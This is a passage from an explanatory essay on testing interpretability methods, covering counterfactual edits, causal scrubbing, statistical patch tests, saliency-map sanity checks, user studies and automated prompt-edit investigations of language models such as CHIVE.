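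The remedy suits a developer who will deploy the retrained network, but an auditor who has to examine an existing network can't use it, because the extra training also changes what the network does on ordinary inputs. For example, the function $f_c$ is a weighted sum of the two features, with weights of 3.5 and −2.5 when $c$ is 3. If training can adjust both weights freely, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are added to the data with the label 1, minimising the squared error makes each weight 2/3, whatever the starting values were. This removes the random part but raises the output at $(1,1)$ from 1 to 4/3. The remedy also covers only the kinds of edit in the extra training data. Training on inputs with missing words would not prepare a network for an inserted word or a second goal block.

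### Retraining from scratch and swapping activations

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) had also used retraining to address this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest with the average colour, in both training and test images, and trained new networks from scratch. If the ranking was good, the new networks should do badly.

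A control experiment that removed pixels at random showed why retraining was needed. A network with 76.68% accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were missing. New networks trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information. Lost information therefore can't explain most of the first network's drop in accuracy. After retraining, gradient maps and integrated gradients ranked the importance of pixels no better than chance.

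Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose attributions they are judging. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the procedure as identifying the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular network. In the skin-lesion case, a new network trained on photographs without ink would learn to use the lesion and might do well. The test would then rate the ink as unimportant, even if the original network had relied only on the ink.

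In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a test that keeps the weights fixed and uses only activations from real inputs. The tester writes down which hidden activations matter for a behaviour and which feature of the input each one represents. An algorithm then swaps activations between inputs wherever this hypothesis implies that doing so is harmless. For example, if a unit supposedly records only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, the algorithm can replace its activation for an input that starts with 5 with its activation for one that starts with 8. The algorithm makes many such swaps at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

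Simpler tests set a unit to zero or to its average, but the network may never produce those values itself. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a network that happens to output larger numbers when one irrelevant unit is exactly at its average. Setting the unit to its average makes it seem useful on data where the output was already too high, because the error grows, and harmful on data where the output was too low, because the error shrinks.

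Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that checks whether brackets balance. A hypothesis about which three parts matter preserved 93% of the network's performance, and a more detailed one about how those parts work preserved 72%. One of the researchers later wrote in the comments that they didn't really know what such percentages meant, or whether they were good or bad.

Because the method uses only real data, it can't distinguish an ink detector from a lesion detector if ink and lesions always occur together in the dataset. The permitted swaps are the same for both. A reader asked whether one could add changes that *should* alter the behaviour and check that they do. The Redwood Research team replied that such changes might take the network off distribution, where a test could fail even though the hypothesis was correct on the training distribution. The function $f_c$ is an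 example of this.

### Two claims that need different evidence

The tester can resolve much of the dilemma by stating whether the hypothesis concerns the rule that the network uses on familiar inputs or what the network will do after its environment changes. For example, $f_c$ averages the features on familiar inputs. Its output of 3.5 at $(1,0)$ is consistent with that claim, but refutes the prediction that it will return 0.5 if only the first feature is present.

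The objection matters little for a claim about a new environment, as long as the input could occur there. For example, an agent could bring about the gridworld transition without a goal by removing the goals itself. It would then collect a reward of about 1, whether the network returned that value because of a learned rule or by accident.

The table applies the distinction to the skin-lesion network.

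| Input | Evidence about the rule on familiar photographs | Evidence about use in a new clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs from the original source | Weak, because ink and dangerous lesions occur together | Weak, because the new clinic may not mark lesions |
| The same photographs with the ink cleanly erased | Good, if the erasing changes nothing else | Good for clinics with similar cameras and patients |
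| Unmarked lesions from another clinic | Limited, because lighting, cameras and patients differ too | Direct, for that clinic |
| The same photographs with a grey square over the ink | Limited, because the network may respond to the square | Very little, unless the clinic's photographs contain such squares |

An unnatural input can also be good evidence about the rule a network follows on familiar inputs, if the network returns the output that the hypothesis predicted. Suppose a strange input has a 50% chance of disrupting the network, so that its output follows neither of two rival rules. Suppose a disrupted output falls near the first rule's prediction 10% of the time, near the second rule's prediction 10% of the time, and elsewhere 80% of the time. An output near the first rule's prediction then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 if the first rule is right and 0.05 if the second is,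 a ratio of 11 to 1. An output elsewhere has a probability of 0.4 under either rule, so it favours neither. Even if the chance of disruption is 90%, an output near the first rule's prediction is about twice as likely if the first rule is right (0.19 against 0.09).

In the gridworld, the large negative output for many goals matched neither the true rule's prediction of 1 nor the conjecture's prediction of 0, so by itself it is weak evidence about which one the network follows on ordinary transitions. The output near 0 for two goals matched the conjecture, but 0 is also the reward for every step that doesn't reach the goal, so a network that was failing on the unnatural input might have returned 0 anyway. The output near 1 with no goal visible is harder to explain as an accident.

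### From one edit to a statistical test

Suppose a tester erases the ink from a photograph of skin and the network's score for cancer falls from 0.92 to 0.71. To judge whether this fall is large, the tester has to compare it with the effects of many similar edits. Erasing a patch of plain skin with the same tool might lower the score almost as much, because the tool leaves a smear.

Burns and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. They replace one patch of an image $K$ times with contents drawn from a reference distribution, which describes what the patch might plausibly contain given the rest of the image. In practice, a generative in-filling model supplies the draws. If $t$ is the network's output for the original image and $\tilde t_k$ its output for the $k$th altered one, the p-value is

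$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde t_k \ge t\}}{K + 1}$$

The null hypothesis is that the original output is no higher than one would expect if the contents of the patch had come from the reference distribution. In the borderline case, the original patch is one more draw from that distribution, so its output is equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ outputs, and a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. Burns and colleagues chose this over the more obvious null hypothesis that the patch has no effect, which is false for almost every patch because almost any change to an image slightly alters a neural network's output.

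Another problem is that when many patches are tested, some unimportant ones will pass by chance. With 20 unimportant patches and a p-value cutoff of 0.2, about four will pass. Burns and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among the patches reported as important. Their first test uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$th with $\alpha i / N$, where $\alpha$ is the share of false findings the tester will tolerate. An invented example with five patches, 99 replacements for each and $\alpha = 0.2$ shows how it works.

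| Patch | Replacements that score at least as high as the original | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Centre of the lesion | 4 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Edge of the lesion | 12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Hair | 40 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Plain skin | 69 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The procedure finds the last row whose p-value is within its limit and selects that row and every row above it. Here it selects the ink and the centre of the lesion. A plain cut-off of 0.2 would also have selected the edge. With only 19 replacements, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so the ink could not have met its own limit of 0.04.

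Generating thousands of replacements for every patch takes too long with large image models, so Burns and colleagues also propose a faster test that needs only one. It computes the difference $z_i = t - \tilde t_i$ for each patch and reports every patch with $z_i \ge z^*$, where the threshold $z^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : z_i \le -z^*\}}{\#\{i : z_i \ge z^*\}} \le \alpha$$

For an unimportant patch, the replacement is as likely to raise the output as to lower it. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones arose by chance. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a tester can report ten patches only if at most one patch has an equally large negative difference.

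The proof for the faster test requires the differences to be independent. For a collection of separate images with up to $N$ patches each, the proven bound on the false discovery rate rises to $N\alpha$. Burns and colleagues tested 222 hand-chosen patches in 50 photographs at $\alpha = 0.2$, so at least one photograph had five or more patches. The bound was therefore at least 1, which is no guarantee because a rate cannot exceed 1. The evidence that the test works in practice comes from simulations in which the important features were known. Across 16 combinations of test, data and model, the share of findings that were false exceeded the target of 0.2 only once, at 0.212. The share of important features found ranged from 0% to 98%, so a patch that the test leaves out may still be important.

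On the photographs, the faster test selected 72 of the 222 patches. One photograph shows two impalas. Replacing the right animal lowered the network's probability for "impala" from 0.904 to 0.307, while replacing the left one lowered it only to 0.898. LIME, a popular attribution method that fits a linear model to the network's outputs near one input, had highlighted only the left animal.

A photograph of an airship shows how the test depends on its replacements. Replacing the airship lowered the network's probability for the right label from 0.970 to 0.052, as expected. But replacing a patch of empty sky lowered it to 0.811, and the test also selected the sky, because the in-filling model had drawn something unrealistic there. The off-distribution problem returns whenever the reference distribution is poor, and since a low p-value does not reveal it, someone has to look at the in-filled images.

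"Important" also has a narrow meaning here. In one simulation, the network summed the sizes of all 25 features, so it used every one, but a feature counted as important only if its value came from a different distribution than the replacements. The test can therefore leave out a patch that the network uses heavily, if the patch contains what one would expect there.

### Changing one property gradually

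Patches are a poor fit for properties such as hair colour or the direction an animal faces. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change one such property in small steps and record the output at each. In two of their four experiments, an image-editing model follows a written instruction, such as one to darken an animal's fur, and they gradually increase how strongly it follows the instruction. Their score is the average size of the output's slope along the series:

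$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_X|\big] = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \big|\nabla_x F(I_x)\big|$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of steps, $I_x$ is the image with the property at step $x$, and $F$ is the network's output. They estimate each slope from the outputs for nearby steps. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. Their 2025 preprint shows that with only two images, the score reduces to the difference between the outputs before and after an edit.

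The intermediate steps matter when the output rises and then falls again. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a network that estimates age from a photograph of a young person. As the hair turns from brown to grey, the network may predict an older age, but once the hair is completely white, it may predict a younger age again, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the first and last images would then show no effect.

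Random noise in the outputs can also produce a high score, so they add a significance test. They shuffle the outputs among the steps 10,000 times, recalculate the score each time, and require a p-value below 0.01. Shuffling a smooth curve makes it jagged, which lets the test distinguish a systematic response from noise. A significant response can still be small. In one photograph of a dog, darkening the background had a significant effect on all three networks they tested, though one score was only 0.00006.

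Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to tell cats from dogs, one on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. When they darkened a dog's fur, the predictions of both biased networks changed, while the unbiased network's did not. The scores were close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, so the changed predictions were the clearer sign of bias. The scores differed more when averaged over all the test photographs of dark cats, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

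Penzel and Denzler's skin-lesion experiment answers the off-distribution objection well. In a public collection of photographs, colourful stickers appear next to harmless moles, so a network can learn that a sticker means no cancer. Penzel and Denzler trained some networks on data with stickers beside half of the harmless moles and others on data without stickers. They then gradually blended stickers into photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For one type of network, the average score was 0.00531 after biased training and 0.00061 after unbiased training, and the biased network's average prediction changed from melanoma to harmless. If the strangeness of the images alone had caused the response, the unbiased networks should have responded at least as much, since they had seen no stickers in their lesion data. Such comparisons need a second network that lacks the suspected rule,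 which an auditor often doesn't have.

Penzel and Denzler also used their score to predict whether an edit would change a network's answer. For the two biased cat-and-dog networks, its predictions were correct 84.3% and 82.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% and 67.1% for the best saliency method. The comparison is uneven because their score uses the network's outputs throughout the edit, which are almost the answer itself, while the saliency predictions used how much the maps changed. Penzel and Denzler say they want to complement saliency maps, not replace them, and that a tester must already have a property in mind.

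An image-editing model can also make changes it wasn't instructed to make. To avoid this when testing the effect of object orientation, Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals on a turntable. They tested CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Its score for the correct animal was highest when the toy stood sideways to the camera and lower when it faced towards or away from it. A faulty edit can't explain the difference, because all the pictures were real photographs of the same toy.

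### What a tester should report

A reader can judge a response to an unnatural input only if the tester reports how they changed the input, including the tool, the size of the change and the number of other edits they tried. Reporting only the most dramatic of 50 edits risks a false discovery, just as testing 50 patches without controlling false discoveries does. The result also applies only to the weights tested. Penzel and Denzler followed one network's response to grey hair in a single photograph and found that it rose and fell sharply throughout training, although the network classified the original photograph correctly after every pass through the data.

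Most edits change something besides their target, which is the fat-hand problem from the Atari experiments. A report of the test should therefore list the side effects the tester can see, such as a smear where the ink was, and include control edits that produce the same side effects without the intended change. Erasing an equal area of plain skin is one such control. Publishing the edited images lets others look for side effects the tester missed.

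The distance from the training data is harder to state, because no single number measures it. The tester can show the most similar training examples and say which feature or combination of features never occurred among them. Burns and colleagues suggest using a separate model to judge whether a replacement looks realistic. If the developer can train several networks that differ only in their random seed, the tester can run the edited input through all of them. Widely different outputs would suggest that the training data did not determine the response, as with the value of $c$ in $f_c$. Similar outputs would make it less likely that the response depends on the seed, though it could still result from the design the networks share.

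## Benchmarks with known answers and studies of human users

Michaud and colleagues recommend saliency maps as a source of ideas about what to edit in an input. There are two ways to check whether the maps provide good ideas. Researchers can build networks that rely on a feature they chose, then see whether the maps highlight it. They can also show people the maps and see whether their guesses about a network improve.

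### Randomising the network

A map that suggests hypotheses about a network should at least depend on that network. This is not guaranteed, because an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures much like saliency maps without using a network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore compared maps of the same image before and after destroying what the network had learned. They did this in two ways:

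- **Random weights.** They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others fixed.
- **Random labels.** They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, this network did no better than chance.

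A faithful map should change substantially in both tests. The gradient of a linear scorer, for example, is just its weights, so new weights give a new map. If a map of a CT scan stays the same after someone shuffles the diagnoses in the training data, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the network's weights were random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation by those from Grad-CAM.

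Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The results differ because integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline the bright parts of an image can still get large scores from a random network. Someone who saw the bird in the map might assume that the map was working.

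Later papers disputed the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some failures came from the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct map would then look the same for both. In one of the tasks they built, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the test. Their evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that a method can fail the test on one task and pass it on another.

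Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a method can pass these checks without revealing anything about the network. A method that ignores the network and draws new random noise each time gets a nearly perfect score, because its maps before and after the network's weights are randomised are unrelated. Gradient maps are noisy, so they may pass partly for this reason.

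They also point out that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when layers are randomised. Suppose the first layer of a network computes $x_1 + x_2$ and ignores $x_3$. Whatever the later layers do, $x_3$ cannot affect the output, so it should stay dark on the map when someone randomises those layers. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred highlighted regions and measured the change in output, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients, though the blurred images were off-distribution.

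Randomisation checks can identify a method that produces much the same map whatever the network does, but passing them is weak evidence that the method's maps highlight the right features.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can check whether a saliency map is right only if they know which parts of the image the network uses. An outline of the bird in a photograph doesn't show this, because the network may rely on the sky. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids the problem by placing geometric shapes on cluttered backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds don't predict the label, so a map that highlights them is wrong.

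One experiment in *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with a formula. If $G$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object and $S$ is the set of visible pixels, the output is

$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Hiding a quarter of the object lowers the output from 1 to 0.75. The correct map gives every pixel of the object the same score and every other pixel a score of zero. This function is linear, so a method that succeeds here may still fail on a network in which features interact.

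*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, describes a three-step protocol for text classifiers. Researchers insert words that give away the label, verify that the trained network uses them, and check whether an attribution method ranks them among the most important. The second step is necessary because the network may not learn to use the inserted words.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used a similar design with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on data in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. A second group was trained with the watermark on half of the photographs of each animal, and a third with no watermarks. The first group learned the shortcut of relying on the watermark. The probability that these networks gave a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random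 cat was 0.92 when the watermarks followed the same pattern as in training, but 0.79 when they were equally common on both animals.

If the maps reflected what each network had learned, the watermark should have been much brighter for the first group. Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, and divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while how the network was trained explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector. One of the five methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, which was known for revealing that a classifier relied on a photographer's watermark to recognise horses. With the same settings, it also highlighted watermarks for networks trained without any.

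The maps may have been right that the networks were sensitive to the watermark. For the networks trained without watermarks, the same probability fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.85 on photographs where most of the dogs had a watermark, so the watermark affected their output. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which discard the signs that had distinguished trained from random networks in the tests of integrated gradients. But someone using these maps to choose what to investigate would suspect the watermark in all three groups, although only one had learned to treat it as evidence. Comparing the networks' accuracy on photographs with different watermark patterns distinguished the groups.

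Saliency maps did better in a small test in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A network trained with a marker in one corner was 98% accurate on marked images and 63% accurate on clean ones. On marked images, the brightest point of the map was in that corner 96% of the time for a plain saliency map and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. It was rarely there for a network trained without the marker. The network trained with the marker relied on its shortcut more heavily than the cat-and-dog networks did, and the test used the brightest point instead of average scores. Either difference might explain the better result.

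### Finding a flaw nobody suspects

In these tests, the researchers knew where to look. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a problem closer to a real audit in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 labels. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes a network give a particular wrong label when a trigger is present. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that produced the label "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, such as a jelly-bean texture, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that produced the label "cicada".

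The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of new images, and the objects on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little sign of a problem.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools from the Captum library on 100 images containing patch triggers, measuring how well each map correlated with the patch's true location. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, and it did so on both networks. The gradient, LIME and three other methods that perturb the input were modestly better than the edge detector on average, but most of the remaining tools were not.

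Correlation is a strict measure of a saliency map when the user only needs a hint about where to look. A trigger patch covers about 8% of the image. A map that marked a tenth of the patch and nothing else would show the right place, but its correlation with the whole patch would be only about 0.30.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that synthesise inputs. The tester names a label, such as "cicada", and an algorithm searches for an image or patch that raises the network's score for that label, so the tester doesn't need an image that contains the trigger. The most successful method adjusts the internal numbers of an image generator until it produces a patch that, when pasted into other images, makes the network give them that label.

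The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Each group saw images from one method, or from all nine together, and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. The table gives the average percentage who chose correctly. Random guessing would average 12.5%.

| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that most excite the label's output unit (best version) | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
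| Patches from the adjusted generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Images from all nine methods | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

With the generator's patches, 98% of people identified the fork. No method helped people identify styles, and some of the images led people to choose the wrong option more often than they would have by guessing.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis is more practical for debugging than attribution, but they did not compare the two directly. They scored the attribution maps by correlation and did not show them to people. The synthesis methods also started with the wrong label that the trojan causes, and people chose the trigger from eight options. An auditor would not have those options and might have to search all 1,000 labels. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find.

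The attribution tools had an even larger advantage, because every image they received contained the trigger. If no image contains a fork, the tools have no fork to score, and every map may look sensible. If one image in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 has a little under a 10% chance of including one. If the auditor finds a dinner table labelled "cicada", they can already tell from the label that something is wrong, and the map can only help narrow down the cause.

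*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary shortcuts, since heat maps can look valid on images that don't contain the misleading feature. It describes SpRAy, a technique that groups similar heat maps from a whole dataset so that a person doesn't have to inspect each one. This makes a rare shortcut easier to notice, provided the dataset includes images that contain it.

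A marker that always appears in the same place is a partial exception, because its absence is also informative and the network may respond to that place in every image. In the textbook's test, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in the empty corner for 92% of clean images, compared with 56% for the plain saliency map. A bright but empty corner is a good reason to look through the training data. Similarly, the score display in Seaquest was in every frame, so any occlusion map could reveal it. A fork can appear anywhere, so when it is absent the map has no particular place to highlight.

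A person can test whether a fork is the trigger by adding one to a photograph to make a counterfactual input, but they must first suspect forks. Synthesis methods search for such triggers without a person having to guess the trigger first.

### What people learn from the maps

Even an accurate map only helps if people draw the right conclusion from it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that most evaluations of attribution methods have not involved people at all. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and kept the answers of 42. Each person did two tasks after studying 32 examples for each:

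- **Choosing a network.** One network detected buses and trains. The other was supposed to, but its training data had labelled cars, vans and trucks as the target. Participants said which network would be more likely to classify particular images correctly, and which they would deploy in various situations.
- **Predicting a change.** Participants saw an image, the network's answer, and a copy with a large region blurred. They said whether the answer would change.

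One group saw no maps. The others saw maps from Grad-CAM, from an "oracle", or from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. The researchers drew the oracle maps using simple rules based on the networks' actual answers. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated the right answer. Some groups saw maps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the questions.

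| Maps shown | Choosing a network | Predicting a change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.0083. The closest to significance was a fall from 67.8% to 48.9% (p = 0.010). With about six people in each group, the study could have missed a useful gain. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 10 percentage points either way. Their width suggests that the researchers treated every answer as independent, even though each person gave at least 12, so the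 real uncertainty is probably larger.

The paper's abstract reports that explanations did help people describe the networks more accurately. This would matter more than the accuracy scores if the purpose of a map is to suggest a hypothesis, since a person can test a description such as "this one detects cars". But the improvement occurred with only one kind of map and one task.

| Correct observation | No maps | SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM | Oracle |
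|---|---|---|---|
| One network mistakes cars for buses or trains | 16.7% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Blurring doesn't change a negative answer | 83.3% | 12.5% | 33.3% |

These percentages come from groups of 6, 24 and 12 people, and Im and colleagues did not report a significance test for them. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, the probability that chance alone would produce a gain as large as the oracle's in the first row is about 0.3. The probability for a drop as large as the one with real maps in the second row is about 0.002. The evidence that real maps distracted people from a simple pattern is therefore stronger than the evidence that the oracle helped them find one.

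Im and colleagues suggest that the maps were distracting because people who had one for every image tended to interpret each map separately, and so may have missed patterns across images. One person who saw Grad-CAM maps thought the network had trouble with vehicles at certain angles. Participants also interpreted the oracle maps in very different ways, and one concluded that a network "looks for long horizontal smears".

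The oracle map result suggests that a map could help people form hypotheses if it highlighted the right thing clearly enough. The researchers needed to know the answers to draw that map, so the result doesn't show that existing methods can help in this way. The wrong guesses still have some value because they can be tested. For example, a person could test the idea about angles by photographing a bus from several directions. But the participants could not edit images and run the networks on them, so the study doesn't show whether testing would have corrected their mistakes.

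Earlier studies had also found little benefit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite a 2017 experiment in which saliency maps did not help people predict the behavior of a network that answers questions about images, and a 2020 experiment in which maps helped only weakly with predictions for new images.

More recent studies have had more participants but have measured other things. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heat maps and chose which object the network was focusing on. Their answers can be right or wrong, but identifying a highlighted object is easier than predicting what the network will do without it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the network's decision and whether they trusted its classification. A convincing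 but wrong map could get high ratings on both questions.

### Whether exploration has to be falsifiable

Leavitt and Morcos argue that a vivid picture can make people feel they understand a network even if the picture is inaccurate. Many saliency methods highlight edges, which people also notice, so a map that mostly traces edges will tend to match what people expect. They compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people interpret inkblots according to their own concerns. They recommend comparing maps with a baseline such as an edge detector, measuring results over many inputs, and stating falsifiable hypotheses.

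One of their examples starts from the claim that units which respond to particular features are the "foundation" of a network's function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. They replace it with the prediction that removing units that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop for more selective units. They also state a rival prediction, that removing a combined signal spread across many units will do more damage.

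A defender of saliency maps can reply that a source of ideas doesn't have to meet this standard. In the gridworld, the evidence for the shortcut came from the edited transitions, and it would have been just as good if the idea had come from a lucky guess. Leavitt and Morcos agree that an interpretability method can supply an intuition for other methods to test, but they complain that researchers too often stop before the test. Atrey and colleagues' survey of saliency claims supports that complaint.

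The reply supports using a map to suggest a particular guess, but the claim that saliency maps are a good source of guesses implies that people who use them will find the right rule sooner. Building and running a test for each wrong guess takes time. If the maps suggest the watermark regardless of what the network has learned, an edge detector could suggest it with less computation. A map can also distract people from a better idea, as probably happened in the blurring task.

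Researchers could directly test whether saliency maps help people find a rule planted in a network. Two groups would get the same network and the same tools for editing its inputs, but only one group would get saliency maps. The researchers could then count how many tests each group needed to find the rule, and how often each group settled on a wrong one.

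## Edited prompts as tests of explanations of language models

Researchers have run a similar comparison on language models, with AI agents in place of human participants and other tools in place of saliency maps. The comparison needed thousands of counterfactual inputs, which would be slow to make for photographs or Atari games, but text is easier to edit. A person can change a word in a prompt (the text that a language model receives) in a few seconds, and deleting a sentence doesn't leave a smear, as deleting part of an image can. Another model can also write the edits, as *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) proposed.

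Measuring the effect of an edit is harder with a language model than with an image classifier, which normally returns the same scores for the same image. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random according to its computed probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a mistake in one response and not in the next. To test an edit, someone has to sample many responses to each version of the prompt and compare how often the behaviour occurs. They also need a way to decide whether a response shows the behaviour. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a classifier for this, then looks for what in the prompt leads to responses classified as showing the behaviour.

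### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automate the whole procedure with a system they call CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sample 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows that behaviour.
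3. Have an investigator agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments. After each edit, CHIVE samples 30 new responses, and another model answers the yes-or-no question for each one.
4. Have an independent judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, from 1 to 10.

The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout an investigation, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit its explanation. For their evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues averaged five scores from the judge and kept investigations with an average of at least 8. The judge doesn't take part in the experiments, but like the investigator it is Opus 4.6, so it may overlook the same alternatives. The researchers expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they base their evaluation on the measured changes in frequency, which don't depend on whether the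 explanation is right.

### The misleading parameter names

One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma instead gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, often after tracing the arithmetic correctly. The investigator suspected the parameter names, since `max` is not actually the maximum. Its experiments gave these results:

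| Version of the prompt | Responses that misstate the range |
|---|---|
| Original (`max` and `min`) | 87% |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
| Renamed `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Renamed `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Original function without the rest of the script | 93% |
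| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Request added to find bugs in the function | 43% |

Renaming the parameters does not change what the function computes, so the drop to 3% is good evidence that the names cause the mistake. The result for `upper` and `lower` suggests that the cause is the meaning of the names, not the particular words `max` and `min`. Removing the rest of the script made no clear difference, which counts against the hypothesis that the surrounding code caused the mistake.

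The mistake also mostly requires both names. Replacing `max` alone lowers the error rate by 70 percentage points and replacing `min` alone lowers it by 80, but replacing both lowers it by only 83. An occlusion map of the prompt could correctly mark both names as important, but its two scores would not show this interaction.

The investigator's report is less convincing about the request to find bugs. It claims to refute the hypothesis that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code in order to stay helpful, even though the request halved the error rate. The request could have made the model more willing to criticize the code or made it check the arithmetic more carefully. The experiment does not separate these effects, so it does not refute the hypothesis.

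### What 30 samples can measure

Suppose a behaviour has a frequency of $p_1$ in $n$ responses to the original prompt and $p_2$ in $n$ responses to the edited one. The standard error of the difference is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. With 30 responses per version, the margin is widest when both frequencies are near 50%, at about 25 percentage points. For the change to `a` and `b`, it is about 14 points, which is small compared with the drop of 83. For the explanatory comment, the drop was 13 points and the margin is 20, so the experiment can't show whether the comment helped at all.

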